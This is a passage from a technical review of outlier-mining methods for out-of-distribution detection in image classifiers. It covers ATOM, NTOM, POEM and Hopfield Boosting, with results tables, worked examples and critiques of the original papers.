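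For a detector with an outlier class, the loss on an outlier is −ln p, where p is the outlier-class probability. The gradient on the outlier logit is p − 1, so an outlier at p = 0.5 pushes that logit up with strength 0.5, and one at p = 0.999 with strength only 0.001. In a batch of 128 outliers with one at p = 0.5 and 127 at p = 0.999, the average push is about 0.005, compared with 0.5 if all 128 were at p = 0.5. The easy outliers do no direct harm, but they take up places in the batch that harder ones could have filled.

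To check how quickly this happens, Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on random outliers from Tiny Images for 100 passes over the known data and scored 400,000 random images from the pool every ten passes. By the thirtieth pass, most outlier-class probabilities were close to 1, and the imbalance grew as training continued.

### Earlier ways to favour hard outliers

Chen and colleagues trace the idea of mining hard outliers to a 1995 thesis by K. K. Sung, who trained a face detector by gradually adding background pictures that it had misclassified as faces. In their 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used a later version from object detection, Online Hard Example Mining, to give difficult outliers more weight in the OE loss. As mentioned earlier, this improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise.

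Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures, but their explanation is plausible. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph but not in noise. A detector can learn to use this cue, but not from a photograph of a fox. They concluded that a detector doesn't necessarily learn everything it needs from outliers close to the known data.

Li and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, used hard outliers to shrink the pool. They wanted a small subset that would train a detector as well as the full collection does. Their method gives every image in the pool a weight, starting at 1, and alternates between two updates:

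- The classifier takes a step that lowers its loss on the known data plus the weighted average of its losses on the outliers.
- The weights take a step that *raises* the weighted average, so an image gains weight if its loss is above the average and loses weight if it is below.

The second update deliberately works against the first. If both lowered the loss, the weights would concentrate on images to which the classifier already gives nearly uniform predictions. The classifier would then change little, and Li and Vasconcelos found that training with this setup stalled after a few iterations.

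Once the weights are final, the method selects each image with a probability proportional to its weight, up to a maximum of 1. To keep 10% of the pool, it gives an image of average weight a 10% chance and an image with three times that weight a 30% chance.

The pool was the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K, and the detectors used the ordinary uniform target. The FPR95 values below follow the 2018 convention and are averages over six test sets, two of which are noise.

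| Known classes | No outliers (%) | Full pool (%) | Random 10% (%) | Selected 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.45 | 2.21 | 2.85 | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.81 | 8.51 | 11.08 | 6.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.41 | 3.77 | 8.17 | 1.25 |

The selected tenth's AUROC was only 0.04 points below the full pool's on CIFAR-10 and higher on the other two datasets. The Tiny ImageNet result needs some caution because its 200 classes are also ImageNet classes and would make up a fifth of the pool unless removed. The main text doesn't mention removing them.

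Selection mattered more when the subset was smaller. With 1% of the pool, or about 12,800 images, AUPR on CIFAR-100 was 63.84% for random images and 80.54% for selected ones. The benefit also depended on the network. With 10% of the pool, selecting images specifically for a DenseNet raised AUPR only from 74.72% to 74.95%, and selecting them for a smaller Wide ResNet lowered it from 86.71% to 86.05%.

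A team can reuse one selection for several classifiers instead of repeating the work for each. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on the tenth chosen for CIFAR-100 had an AUPR of 94.56%, compared with 94.16% using its own selection and 92.92% using random images.

However, the selection also picked out known classes. For CIFAR-10, the five ImageNet categories whose share grew most were sorrel (a chestnut horse), tabby, airliner, Egyptian cat and convertible. Tabbies are cats and airliners are aeroplanes, so they belong to known classes, although Li and Vasconcelos describe most of the five categories as closely related to the known classes. For CIFAR-100, the top five were tiger, jaguar and three kinds of spider, and both "tiger" and "spider" are CIFAR-100 classes.

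### How ATOM selects outliers

A fixed subset can't follow the detector as it improves. ATOM, the method from Chen and colleagues, makes a new selection before every pass over the known data. Its detector has an outlier class, and for CIFAR each round works as follows:

1. Draw N = 400,000 candidates at random from the pool.
2. Run the current detector on each candidate and record its outlier-class probability.
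3. Sort the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest. The detector is most inclined to accept those at the start of the list.
4. Skip the first fraction q of the list.
5. Train on the next n = 100,000 candidates together with the known data, then start again with a new draw.

The CIFAR training sets have 50,000 images, and each batch combines 64 of them with 128 outliers, so the detector trains on each selected outlier about once per round. It trains on the hardest quarter of the candidates when q = 0 and on the easiest quarter when q = 0.75, the highest possible value. A photograph of a fox might be selected early in training, when its outlier-class probability is 0.1, and drop out ten passes later, when that probability has reached 0.95.

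ATOM also includes adversarial training. For half of the outliers in each batch, it searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the detector more likely to accept the image, then trains on the changed version. Each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This prepares the detector for attackers who alter images in the same way. The mining step scores only unaltered images, so a team can use it without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues call that version NTOM, for natural training with outlier mining.

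### Skipping images of the known classes

Mining selects known-class images along with hard outliers because the detector gives both a low outlier-class probability. Suppose 1% of the 400,000 candidates show a known class, and all 4,000 of these images score lower than any real outlier. With q = 0, all 4,000 are among the 100,000 images selected, making up 4% of them, whereas a random draw of the same size would include about 1,000. With q = 0.125, ATOM skips the 50,000 lowest-scoring candidates, which removes all the known-class images but also the 46,000 hardest real outliers.

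More generally, if the lowest-scoring images are all of known classes and make up a share c of the candidates, with no known classes among the rest, their share of the selection is (c − q) × N/n while q is below c, provided they don't fill the whole selection. Keeping one candidate in eight instead of one in four would therefore give harder outliers but raise the contamination in the example from 4% to 8%.

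In this idealised case, q = 0.01 would be enough. Real scores overlap, because the detector may score an unusual photograph of a dog as more of an outlier than an ordinary photograph of a wolf. Removing most of the dogs therefore means skipping a larger fraction of the pool than the dogs make up.

Chen and colleagues tested five values of q with Tiny Images as the pool. The table gives FPR95 under the modern convention, averaged over six sets of unaltered OOD images. For SVHN, they used 586,056 candidates and kept a quarter of them, as they did for CIFAR.

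| q | Part of the sorted list used | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hardest quarter | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 12.5% to 37.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 25% to 50% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 0.5 | 50% to 75% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 0.75 | Easiest quarter | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

Tiny Images and SVHN don't overlap, so for SVHN even the hardest candidates are real outliers. Skipping the hardest eighth (q = 0.125) multiplied the errors by nearly twenty. On CIFAR-10, q = 0.125 was best, but it beat q = 0 by only about half a point, and each figure comes from one training run. On CIFAR-100, skipping the hardest eighth lowered FPR95 by more than 17 points.

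The difference between the datasets fits the contamination explanation, because a pool contains more pictures of a hundred classes than of ten. Chen and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, since they don't report how many known-class images each setting included. With ImageNet-RC, q = 0 was best for all three known datasets. They attribute this to the pool having far fewer near-duplicates of known images. But Li and Vasconcelos found that the hardest ImageNet pictures for a CIFAR-10 classifier include many cats and horses. Either the random crops in ImageNet-RC hide most of these animals, or training on them as outliers does less harm than the CIFAR-100 results suggest.

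### Choosing q without the test data

A team has to choose q before it sees the test data, so it may not be able to achieve the lowest figure in each column of the table. Chen and colleagues chose q using 10,000 Tiny Images pictures held out from training. They averaged FPR95 over four versions of these pictures: unaltered, corrupted (for example with blur), adversarially altered, and both corrupted and adversarially altered.

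For CIFAR-10, this procedure chose q = 0.125, which was also best on the test data. For CIFAR-100, it chose q = 0.5, so the FPR95 in the main results is 32.30% rather than the 26.91% reached with the best setting. Averaging in the attacked images only partly explains the mismatch, because validating on the unaltered images alone would have chosen q = 0.25. That setting had the lowest validation FPR95, 34.66% compared with 36.75% for q = 0.125, but scored 32.43% on the test data. Since neither way of validating would have found the best setting, about 32% is the fairer estimate of what ATOM achieves on CIFAR-100 with this pool.

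A validation set drawn from the pool also contains some known-class images, so correctly accepting them counts as an error. A team should remove these images by hand or validate on a different source.

The team can also inspect the sorted list directly after a few passes of training by labeling 100 images from each of several positions, such as the first 1% of the list and the points 5%, 10% and 20% of the way down. A sensible first value for q is the position where known-class images become rare. This takes a few hundred labels and no extra training runs, but the team should repeat it later in training because the order of the list changes.

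### Mined outliers against random ones

To isolate the effect of mining, Chen and colleagues trained ATOM's detector with the same objective but random outliers. The adversarial changes to the attacked images in the last column have the same maximum size as those in training.

| Known classes | Training | FPR95, unaltered (%) | AUROC, unaltered (%) | FPR95, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random outliers, adversarial training | 2.65 | 99.11 | 44.31 |
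| CIFAR-10 | NTOM: mining only | 1.87 | 99.28 | 99.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM: mining, adversarial training | 1.69 | 99.20 | 20.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random outliers, adversarial training | 51.50 | 89.62 | 70.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | NTOM: mining only | 36.94 | 92.61 | 99.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM: mining, adversarial training | 32.30 | 93.06 | 38.72 |

With adversarial training in both cases, mining lowered FPR95 on unaltered images by 19 points on CIFAR-100 and by one point on CIFAR-10. Each figure again comes from a single run, so the CIFAR-10 gain could be due to chance, but the CIFAR-100 gain is too large to be.

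The comparison doesn't include a detector trained with an outlier class and random outliers but without adversarial training, so it doesn't show how much mining helps in ordinary training. Plain OE is the nearest substitute, with an FPR95 of 3.66% on CIFAR-10 and 49.21% on CIFAR-100. NTOM is clearly better than plain OE, but it also uses a different training target and gives the outlier loss twice the weight.

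Mining alone gives no protection against deliberate attacks. NTOM accepted nearly every attacked image, although mining did help with naturally corrupted inputs. Chen and colleagues applied 75 corruptions to each OOD image and kept the version most likely to pass as known. The CIFAR-10 detector trained with NTOM accepted 30.58% of these images, compared with 42.28% for the detector trained adversarially with random outliers.

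The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that being too easy is not the only reason random outliers fail. Training on only the easiest quarter of the candidates gave a lower FPR95 than training on random ones (38.56% compared with 51.50%). On CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter gave a higher FPR95 (5.35% compared with 2.65%), as expected if easiness were the problem.

Known-class images among the outliers could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. A random draw from Tiny Images may include pictures of CIFAR-100 classes, and the easiest quarter hardly any, so part of ATOM's gain may come from avoiding those pictures rather than from finding hard outliers. But the hardest quarter should contain the most known-class images, and it also did better than random outliers, at 44.38%. Without repeated runs, it isn't clear how much of the pattern is chance.

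ATOM's overall advantage over OE held on a second network. With a Wide ResNet and the settings chosen for the original DenseNet, ATOM had an FPR95 of 1.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.03% for OE. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 30.52% for ATOM and 46.14% for OE.

Mining didn't noticeably reduce classification accuracy. ATOM classified 75.06% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 75.05% for a network trained without outliers. But a system that abstains also needs to accept the images it classifies correctly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, ATOM accepted and correctly classified 72.72%, compared with 73.87% for the ordinary network using the softmax score. Images with low softmax scores are often ones the network would have misclassified anyway, so rejecting them does little to lower this percentage. ATOM more often rejects images that it would have classified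 correctly.

None of the six test sets contains pure noise, so these experiments can't show whether ATOM has the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018. A team whose system might receive blank frames or sensor noise should test for them separately. If mining makes detection of these inputs worse, the team could reserve part of each batch for randomly sampled outliers, although neither paper tests this.

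### The Gaussian analysis

Chen and colleagues also studied mining in a mathematical model simple enough to allow a proof. The known data comes from a single Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. In high dimensions, nearly all of its points lie at a distance of about σ√d from μ. The detector is a ball with centre u and radius r, and it accepts an input x if

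‖x − u‖ ≤ r

The test OOD data can have any distribution, provided that at most a small share ε_τ of it lies within a distance τ of μ, where

τ = σ√d + σγ + ε√d

Here γ sets the margin between known and OOD data, and ε is the most an attacker can change any coordinate. The known data alone gives a good estimate of the radius, so the hard part is placing the centre within about γσ of μ.

If d is 10,000 and γ is about 3.2, the known examples lie about 100σ from μ, and without an attacker the OOD data begins at about 103σ. The average of n known examples is typically σ√(d/n) from μ, so, ignoring constants, the detector needs about d/γ², or 1,000, known examples to place its centre within 3.2σ of μ. With only 100, the error is about 10σ.

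Outliers can correct this error if they lie just outside the known data on every side. A ball whose centre is too far to the left extends past the data on that side and contains some of the outliers there. The learning rule therefore searches near the first estimate for the centre whose ball contains the fewest outliers.

This rule fails on a realistic pool. In the model, useful outliers near the boundary and known-class examples each make up a small share ν of the pool, and the rest are easy outliers very far away. Every candidate ball excludes nearly all of the easy outliers, so they don't help distinguish good centres from bad ones. The known-class examples bias the rule against well-placed balls, because those balls contain more of them.

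For example, a pool of 10,000 examples might include 100 useful outliers and 100 known-class examples. A well-placed ball might contain none of the useful outliers and all 100 known-class examples, for a total of 100. A badly placed ball might contain 5 useful outliers and 60 known-class examples, for a total of 65, so the rule would choose it over the well-placed one.

Mining fixes this by computing an initial centre from the known data and keeping only outliers whose distance from it is between two limits, a and b. The lower limit removes most known-class examples, as q does in ATOM, and the upper limit removes most easy outliers. The rule then searches again using only the remaining outliers.

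Proposition 1 in the paper states that, for suitable limits and under some conditions on the distances, this procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − α if

n ≥ (Cd/γ⁴) × log(1/α) known examples

n′ ≥ exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²) × log(dσ/α) outliers

C is a sufficiently large constant. The useful outliers lie on a sphere around μ, and η measures how completely they cover it. It is the lowest density anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread. The detector succeeds if it rejects at most a fraction exp(−cγ²) of known inputs, where c is another constant, and accepts at most a fraction ε_τ of OOD inputs, even under attack. The number of known examples falls by a factor of γ², from 1,000 to 100 in the example.

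However, the number of outliers required can be enormous. In the same example, γ⁴ is 100, so even with C = 1 the exponential factor is about 10⁴³. This happens because, in high dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere lies almost at right angles to any given direction, so hardly any outliers fall where a misplaced ball sticks out. If the useful outliers cover the sphere evenly, their average is a good estimate of μ, and the requirement drops to roughly d/(ν²γ²), which is still 10 million when 1% of the pool is useful. Both figures are sufficient, and a detector might succeed with fewer outliers, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

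The proposition also covers only one round of selection for a ball around one Gaussian, while ATOM repeatedly selects outliers for a neural network as it trains. Chen and colleagues say the analysis extends to mixtures of Gaussians, which would be closer to a dataset with several classes. The proof shows that suitable limits exist, but it sets them using the distance of the useful outliers from μ. Practitioners don't know that distance, so they can't use the proof to choose q.

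The most important assumption for choosing a pool is that useful outliers surround the known data on every side. A real pool has gaps, and sorting by score doesn't fill them. If the 100,000 lowest-scoring candidates for a dog classifier are nearly all foxes and wolves, the detector trains mostly on one part of its boundary and learns little about the rest.

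## Mining with a separate model of the boundary

ATOM and NTOM choose outliers by the detector's own scores, which are least reliable when mining starts. After one pass over the data, for example, a network might reject images largely by colour because few of its in-distribution dog images show grass. It would then give a wolf on grass a high outlier-class probability and a brown armchair a low one, so mining would select the armchair, even though the wolf is the more useful outlier. Rescoring the pool before every pass corrects such mistakes as the network improves, but until then the network trains on outliers that are hard only because its boundary is still badly placed.

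Ming and colleagues call this kind of mining greedy because it uses a single estimate of the boundary without accounting for its uncertainty. Their method, POEM (posterior sampling-based outlier mining), adds a second, much simpler model alongside the classifier to estimate where the boundary is and how far off that estimate could be.

### Thompson sampling

W. R. Thompson proposed the underlying idea in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. Suppose medicine A has cured 60 of 100 patients and medicine B has cured 2 of 4. A greedy doctor would always prescribe A and never find out whether B is better. In Thompson sampling, the doctor draws a plausible cure rate for each medicine from its posterior distribution, which describes how likely each rate is given the results so far. The next patient gets the medicine with the higher draw. If every rate was equally likely at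 the outset, B has the higher draw about 32% of the time. Each new result narrows the posterior, so a bad medicine soon stops being chosen.

POEM treats the boundary between known images and outliers as uncertain. It samples one plausible boundary before each pass over the known data and selects the outliers closest to it.

### How POEM selects outliers

POEM fits a linear function wᵀφ(x) to the network's features φ(x), with a target of +3 for every outlier and −3 for every known image. The logistic function converts these targets to outlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 would need infinite targets. The boundary is where the function's output is zero, so the outlier probability is one half.

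Ordinary regression would give one best weight vector w. Bayesian linear regression gives a distribution over weight vectors. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the targets have noise of variance σ², the posterior is also Gaussian, with

covariance C = (Σ⁻¹ + ΦΦᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

mean m = CΦy/σ²

The columns of Φ are the feature vectors, and y contains their targets. An exact posterior over all the weights of a deep network usually can't be computed, but for one linear layer these two formulas give the exact posterior.

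For CIFAR, each round works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the pool.
2. Draw one weight vector w from the current posterior. In the first round, draw it from the prior.
3. Give each candidate the boundary score −|wᵀφ(x)|. The highest possible score is zero, for a candidate exactly on the drawn boundary.
4. Keep the 50,000 candidates with the highest scores.
5. Train the network for one pass on the known data and these outliers, using the energy margin.
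6. Add the new features to a queue that covers the last four passes, and recompute the posterior from the queue.

Selection and training improve each other because better outliers improve the network's features, which then give the linear model a clearer boundary to estimate. After training, the detector scores inputs by their energy and does not use the linear model.

The absolute value in the boundary score matters for contaminated pools. A clear photograph of a dog with an output of −3 scores −3, the same as an easy outlier with an output of +3, so POEM skips both and prefers images with outputs near zero. NTOM with q = 0 would select the dog photograph first. This may be why POEM works without a setting like q, although Ming and colleagues credit the repeated updates of the boundary. However, POEM also skips real outliers that the linear model places firmly among the known images, and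 training on these may help the detector most.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each image has only two features, the prior covariance is the identity matrix and the noise variance is 1. The queue contains one known image at (1, 0), with target −3, and one outlier at (0, 1), with target +3. Then ΦΦᵀ is the identity, so C is half the identity. The mean is half of (−3, 3), or (−1.5, 1.5).

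The table shows the scores of three candidates under the posterior mean and under one possible draw, w = (−1, 1.4). The last column gives the standard deviation of each candidate's output over all draws.

| Candidate | Score with the mean | Score with the draw | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.4 | 1.00 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | −1.6 | 4.00 |

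Ranking by the mean ties (1, 1) and (4, 4) for first place, but ranking by the draw puts (4, 4) last. Its features are large, so a small change in the weights changes its output a lot, and it lies close to the boundary in few draws. It outranks (0.2, 1) in only about 24% of all draws, whereas ranking by the mean would always put it ahead. Uncertainty therefore reduces the chances of (4, 4) being chosen, unlike in the medicine example, where it gave medicine B more chances. POEM favours outliers that are close to the boundary in many of its plausible positions.

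Suppose POEM then selects (1, 1) and adds it to the queue with a target of +3. If the network's features stay the same, the posterior mean moves to (−0.75, 2.25). The output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1.5, clearly on the outlier side. The output for a candidate at (3, 1), which had looked like a known image, rises from −3 to 0, exactly on the boundary. Ming and colleagues argue more generally that each newly selected outlier lies between the known data and the earlier outliers, so the estimated boundary moves towards the known data.

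Unlike the doctor in Thompson's scheme, who sees whether the patient recovers, POEM gets no feedback on how close a selected outlier was to the true boundary. Every outlier gets the same target of +3, so the regression learns only that an outlier exists at that point.

The example also exaggerates the uncertainty, because it has only two data points. With 100,000 copies of each, the standard deviation of each weight would fall from 0.71 to 0.003, and a draw would hardly differ from the mean. The queue in the CIFAR experiments has room for 200,000 feature vectors. Draws can still vary in directions where the features hardly do, but it isn't obvious that this changes the selection much. Running POEM with the posterior mean instead of a draw would settle this, but Ming and colleagues don't report that experiment. POEM's results therefore support the whole selection procedure more than they support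 Thompson sampling in particular.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

POEM selects outliers differently from NTOM and also uses an energy margin loss instead of training an outlier class. To separate the effects of selection and loss, Ming and colleagues also trained POEM with NTOM's loss. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool.

| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
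|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Energy margin | 4.62 | 19.25 |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Outlier class | 4.38 | 19.96 |
| POEM | Outlier class | 2.81 | 17.11 |
| POEM | Energy margin | 2.54 | 15.14 |

On CIFAR-100, POEM beats NTOM by 4.82 points. Changing how outliers are selected accounts for 2.85 of these points, or about 60%, and changing the loss accounts for the other 1.97. On CIFAR-10, selection accounts for 1.57 points of POEM's 1.84-point lead, or about 85%. With the energy margin fixed, replacing random outliers with POEM's lowers FPR95 by 2.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.11 on CIFAR-100.

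NTOM's figures in the table use q = 0. With q = 0.125, its FPR95 rises to 7.21% on CIFAR-10 and 23.06% on CIFAR-100, so a bad choice of q raises FPR95 by about as much as POEM's selection lowers it.

The 2.85-point gain from selection on CIFAR-100 is a rough estimate. POEM's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.16 points, and the model the team published has an average FPR95 of 12.06%, which is three points better than the five-run average. That difference is as large as the gain itself. Selection probably has some effect, though, because there was a gain on both datasets.

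The description of the ablation also leaves some doubt about what it changed. Ming and colleagues say that the version with NTOM's loss uses the classifier's own output for the outlier class as the boundary function. Taken literally, this means the version has no separate model and improves on NTOM only by taking outliers from both sides of the boundary instead of from the known side first. If so, a team could get much of POEM's benefit by changing one line of NTOM, and that would be worth trying before building the Bayesian regression.

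### What the theorem proves

Theorem 6.1 in the POEM paper gives a mathematical reason for choosing outliers near the boundary. The theorem assumes that the features of known images come from a Gaussian distribution centred at μ, and those of outliers from one centred at −μ. Both have standard deviation σ in every direction, and the length of μ is much greater than σ. The classifier adds up the known examples, subtracts the outliers and divides by the total number of examples to get a vector θ. It accepts an input x if θᵀx is positive.

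The theorem assumes that the selected outliers lie close to the true boundary, meaning that the average absolute value of the ideal output is at most ε. It then gives an upper limit that holds with high probability on the share of known inputs that the classifier rejects and the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The limit falls as ε falls, so outliers closer to the boundary give a better guarantee.

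The improvement is tiny, however. Suppose μ has length 10, σ is 1 and there are far more examples than dimensions. The proof requires ε to be at most 1, and lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the limit on both error rates from about 0.034% to 0.031%. An outlier on the boundary would also be ten standard deviations from the centre of the outlier distribution, so a pool drawn from this model would almost never contain one.

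The theorem doesn't compare selected outliers with random ones either. Applying the same inequalities to a random sample gives a much smaller upper bound on the errors, because the average of random outliers is already close to −μ, which is all this classifier requires. Ming and colleagues sketch an extension in which the outliers and the test inputs vary more widely, and expect a similar result, but they don't derive an explicit bound. The experiments are much better evidence for POEM than the theorem is.

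### Correcting the energy margins

A team that implements POEM from the paper has to correct its energy margins first. With m_in as the limit for known images and m_out as the limit for outliers, the energy-margin loss is

loss = max(0, E(known) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

The POEM paper gives m_in = −7 and m_out = −25, which it describes as the defaults of Liu and colleagues. Any energy between −25 and −7 satisfies both limits, so the loss doesn't force the known images and the outliers to have different energies.

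In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network not yet trained on outliers gave a known image an energy of −11.19 and an image of a house number an energy of −7.11. With the margins as printed in the POEM paper, the loss for both is zero. If m_in is −25 and m_out is −7, the known image adds about 191 to the loss and the house number about 0.01, so training lowers the energy of known images.

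The mistake seems to come from the 2020 paper. Its main text lists candidate values of −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but its appendix reports that the best m_in was −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out at −5 for both. The appendix must be right, because known images should have the lower energy. POEM's printed values are therefore almost certainly swapped, and its good results suggest that the code used the correct ones.

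### Hopfield Boosting

POEM draws a single flat boundary through the feature space. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) uses a boundary that can curve. It stores the features of many known images and many outliers, and compares each new image with all of them. This comparison comes from modern Hopfield networks, a type of memory that retrieves the stored patterns most similar to a query.

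Let ξ be an image's feature vector, scaled to length 1. Let X contain the stored known features and O the stored outlier features, scaled in the same way. The function lse, short for log-sum-exp, is a soft version of the maximum:

lse(z) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(βzᵢ))

Thus lse(Xᵀξ) measures how similar ξ is to the stored known images. The larger β is, the more the nearest ones dominate. The boundary energy is

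E_b(ξ) = lse(Xᵀξ) + lse(Oᵀξ) − 2 × lse((X‖O)ᵀξ)

where X‖O means both sets together. This energy is a different quantity from the energy of the logits in the POEM loss. It has a simple meaning if one treats each stored example as the centre of a small Gaussian and gives both sets equal weight. If p is the resulting probability that ξ is a known image, then exp(βE_b) is proportional to p(1 − p). It is highest where p is one half and falls off on both sides.

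Hopfield Boosting draws outliers with probability proportional to exp(βE_b), and can draw the same one repeatedly. An outlier at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and one at p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.0099, so the method draws the first about 25 times as often. If 1% of the pool is at p = 0.5 and the rest is at p = 0.01, the boundary outliers make up about 20% of each batch, compared with 1% under random sampling. The method still trains on some easy outliers, unlike POEM, which discards everything below its cut-off. An image at p = 0.99, such as a picture of a dog that cleaning failed to remove, has the same low weight as an easy outlier at p = 0.01.

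In the two-dimensional example, scaling to length 1 puts (1, 1) and (4, 4) at the same point, so large features no longer make a candidate's position uncertain. With the same two stored examples and β = 4, the best setting for CIFAR, the method draws (1, 1) and (4, 4) each about six times as often as (0.2, 1).

After each pass, the method stores 50,000 known images and 50,000 outliers, and recomputes the weights of 500,000 outliers, about 40% of ImageNet-RC. The rest get a weight of zero until a later round. The training loss adds the average boundary energy of the known images and outliers in each batch to the ordinary classification loss. Lowering this energy moves images away from the boundary. The method's name comes from boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that are hardest to classify.

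At test time, the detector scores an image by lse(Xᵀξ) − lse(Oᵀξ), the image's similarity to the known images minus its similarity to the outliers. The detector therefore has to store the features of 50,000 outliers after training. In the team's test on a ResNet-18, the comparison added 7.5% to the processing time per image.

### Results for Hopfield Boosting

Hofmann and colleagues compared their method with eight others, including a rerun of POEM. On CIFAR-10, Hopfield Boosting had an FPR95 of 0.92% and POEM 2.28%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 7.94% and 11.76%. The team also removed parts of the method one after another, with these results on CIFAR-10:

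| Method | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) | FPR95 on Places365 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POEM | 2.28 | 99.21 | 7.70 |
| Hopfield Boosting | 0.92 | 99.55 | 4.28 |
| With random outliers | 1.46 | 99.38 | 6.20 |
| With random outliers and no projection head | 2.06 | 98.65 | 8.73 |
| Without the boundary-energy loss | 50.40 | 88.50 | 77.44 |

The projection head is a small extra network that computes the features for the boundary energy, so classification and detection don't have to use exactly the same features. Sampling near the boundary lowered FPR95 by 0.54 points, removing over a third of the errors that remained with random outliers. But Hopfield Boosting with random outliers already beat POEM with mined ones, so most of its lead on CIFAR-10 comes from the loss, the extra network and the test-time score.

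Nearly every method accepted none of the images in iSUN and LSUN-resize, and Hofmann and colleagues also suspect that these images contain traces of resizing. Over the other four test sets, FPR95 averages about 1.4% for Hopfield Boosting and 3.4% for POEM. Some of the remaining errors may be correct acceptances, since many of the Places365 images that the detector accepted most confidently show aeroplanes, horses or cars.

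The rerun also helps explain the odd POEM results mentioned earlier. For CIFAR-10, the POEM paper reports an FPR95 of 13.36% on LSUN-crop and 1.47% on Places365. The rerun reversed the order, with 4.02% on LSUN-crop and 7.70% on Places365. The networks differ, but the reversal makes it more likely that the original paper swapped the two column labels.

The team also tested full-size photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known data and ImageNet-21K as the pool.

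| Method | Average (%) | iNaturalist (%) | Places365 (%) | Textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy margin, random outliers | 51.60 | 49.02 | 70.03 | 29.67 |
| POEM | 50.74 | 45.37 | 68.87 | 31.26 |
| Hopfield Boosting | 36.60 | 11.11 | 53.31 | 44.59 |

POEM's selection hardly helped on ImageNet. Compared with random outliers and the same kind of loss, it improved average FPR95 by less than a point and AUROC by a tenth of a point. Hopfield Boosting was 14 points better than POEM on average but 13 points worse on textures. Its ablation used CIFAR-10, so it can't show how much of the ImageNet gain comes from sampling.

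RecOE's trouble with textures must come partly from its training method, not only from the small number of textures in the pool. The energy margin had much lower errors on textures with the same type of pool, even with random outliers. A team that expects textures or close-ups should therefore test the energy margin too.

### Limits of modelling the boundary

POEM and Hopfield Boosting estimate the boundary between the known images and the pool, which isn't the same as the boundary between the known classes and everything else. If the pool's photographs are blurrier than the known ones, the estimated boundary may partly separate sharp images from blurred ones. The outliers closest to it would then be unusually sharp photographs of any subject instead of photographs that resemble the known classes, so mining can't correct a mismatch in appearance.

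Hofmann and colleagues also tested Hopfield Boosting on datasets designed to expose weaknesses in OOD detectors. The Hopfield Boosting detector wrongly accepted many of the images as in-distribution, as did a detector trained with the energy margin. The low error rates on the usual test sets therefore don't hold for every kind of unfamiliar input.

It is also unclear how a sharper boundary affects classification, and the team warns that its method could reduce accuracy on known images. On CIFAR-10, Hopfield Boosting classified 94.02% of images correctly, compared with 94.83% for plain OE. POEM reached only 89.20% in the rerun, well below the 93.49% reported in its own paper. The team chose Hopfield Boosting's settings by validation FPR95 alone, but a product team would probably want to consider accuracy too.

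### Methods from 2025 and 2026

AOE, a recent method from Wan and colleagues, shapes the boundary by changing the training target rather than by selecting outliers according to their distance from the boundary. Their analysis shows that a well-chosen finite temperature shrinks the differences between the network's predictions less than a uniform target does, and they argue that detection suffers when training suppresses these differences too strongly. A team could in principle combine AOE with mining, since mining changes which outliers the network sees rather than the target it is trained on.

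*BOOD* (2025) generates new images near the boundary instead of searching a pool for them. It finds images of known classes whose features lie close to the boundary between two classes, then changes those features step by step in the direction that raises the loss. This could help if the pool has no examples near some part of the boundary. But an image between "cat" and "dog" may still show a cat or a dog, so the generated images need the same checks for known classes as a scraped pool.

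The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a similar combination for network data, such as molecules. HGOE takes outlier graphs from other datasets and generates more from subgroups of the known graphs. Its loss weights each outlier by how informative it is for the boundary. Like Hopfield Boosting, HGOE emphasises some outliers instead of dividing the pool into selected and rejected examples.

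*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) again mines outliers with the classifier's own output, for datasets in which a few common classes have most of the images and many rare classes have only a few each. It sums the classifier's probabilities for the rare classes. An outlier with a total of 0.9 resembles a rare class, one with 0.1 resembles a common class, and one in between doesn't clearly resemble either. The method selects a roughly equal mix of the three. As with NTOM, the scores can still be wrong early in training, but the selection can't consist entirely of outliers that resemble the common classes. POEM has no such safeguard, because its boundary score measures only how close an outlier is to the boundary, so all 50,000 selected outliers could lie near the same part of the boundary.

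## Selecting a varied subset by clustering

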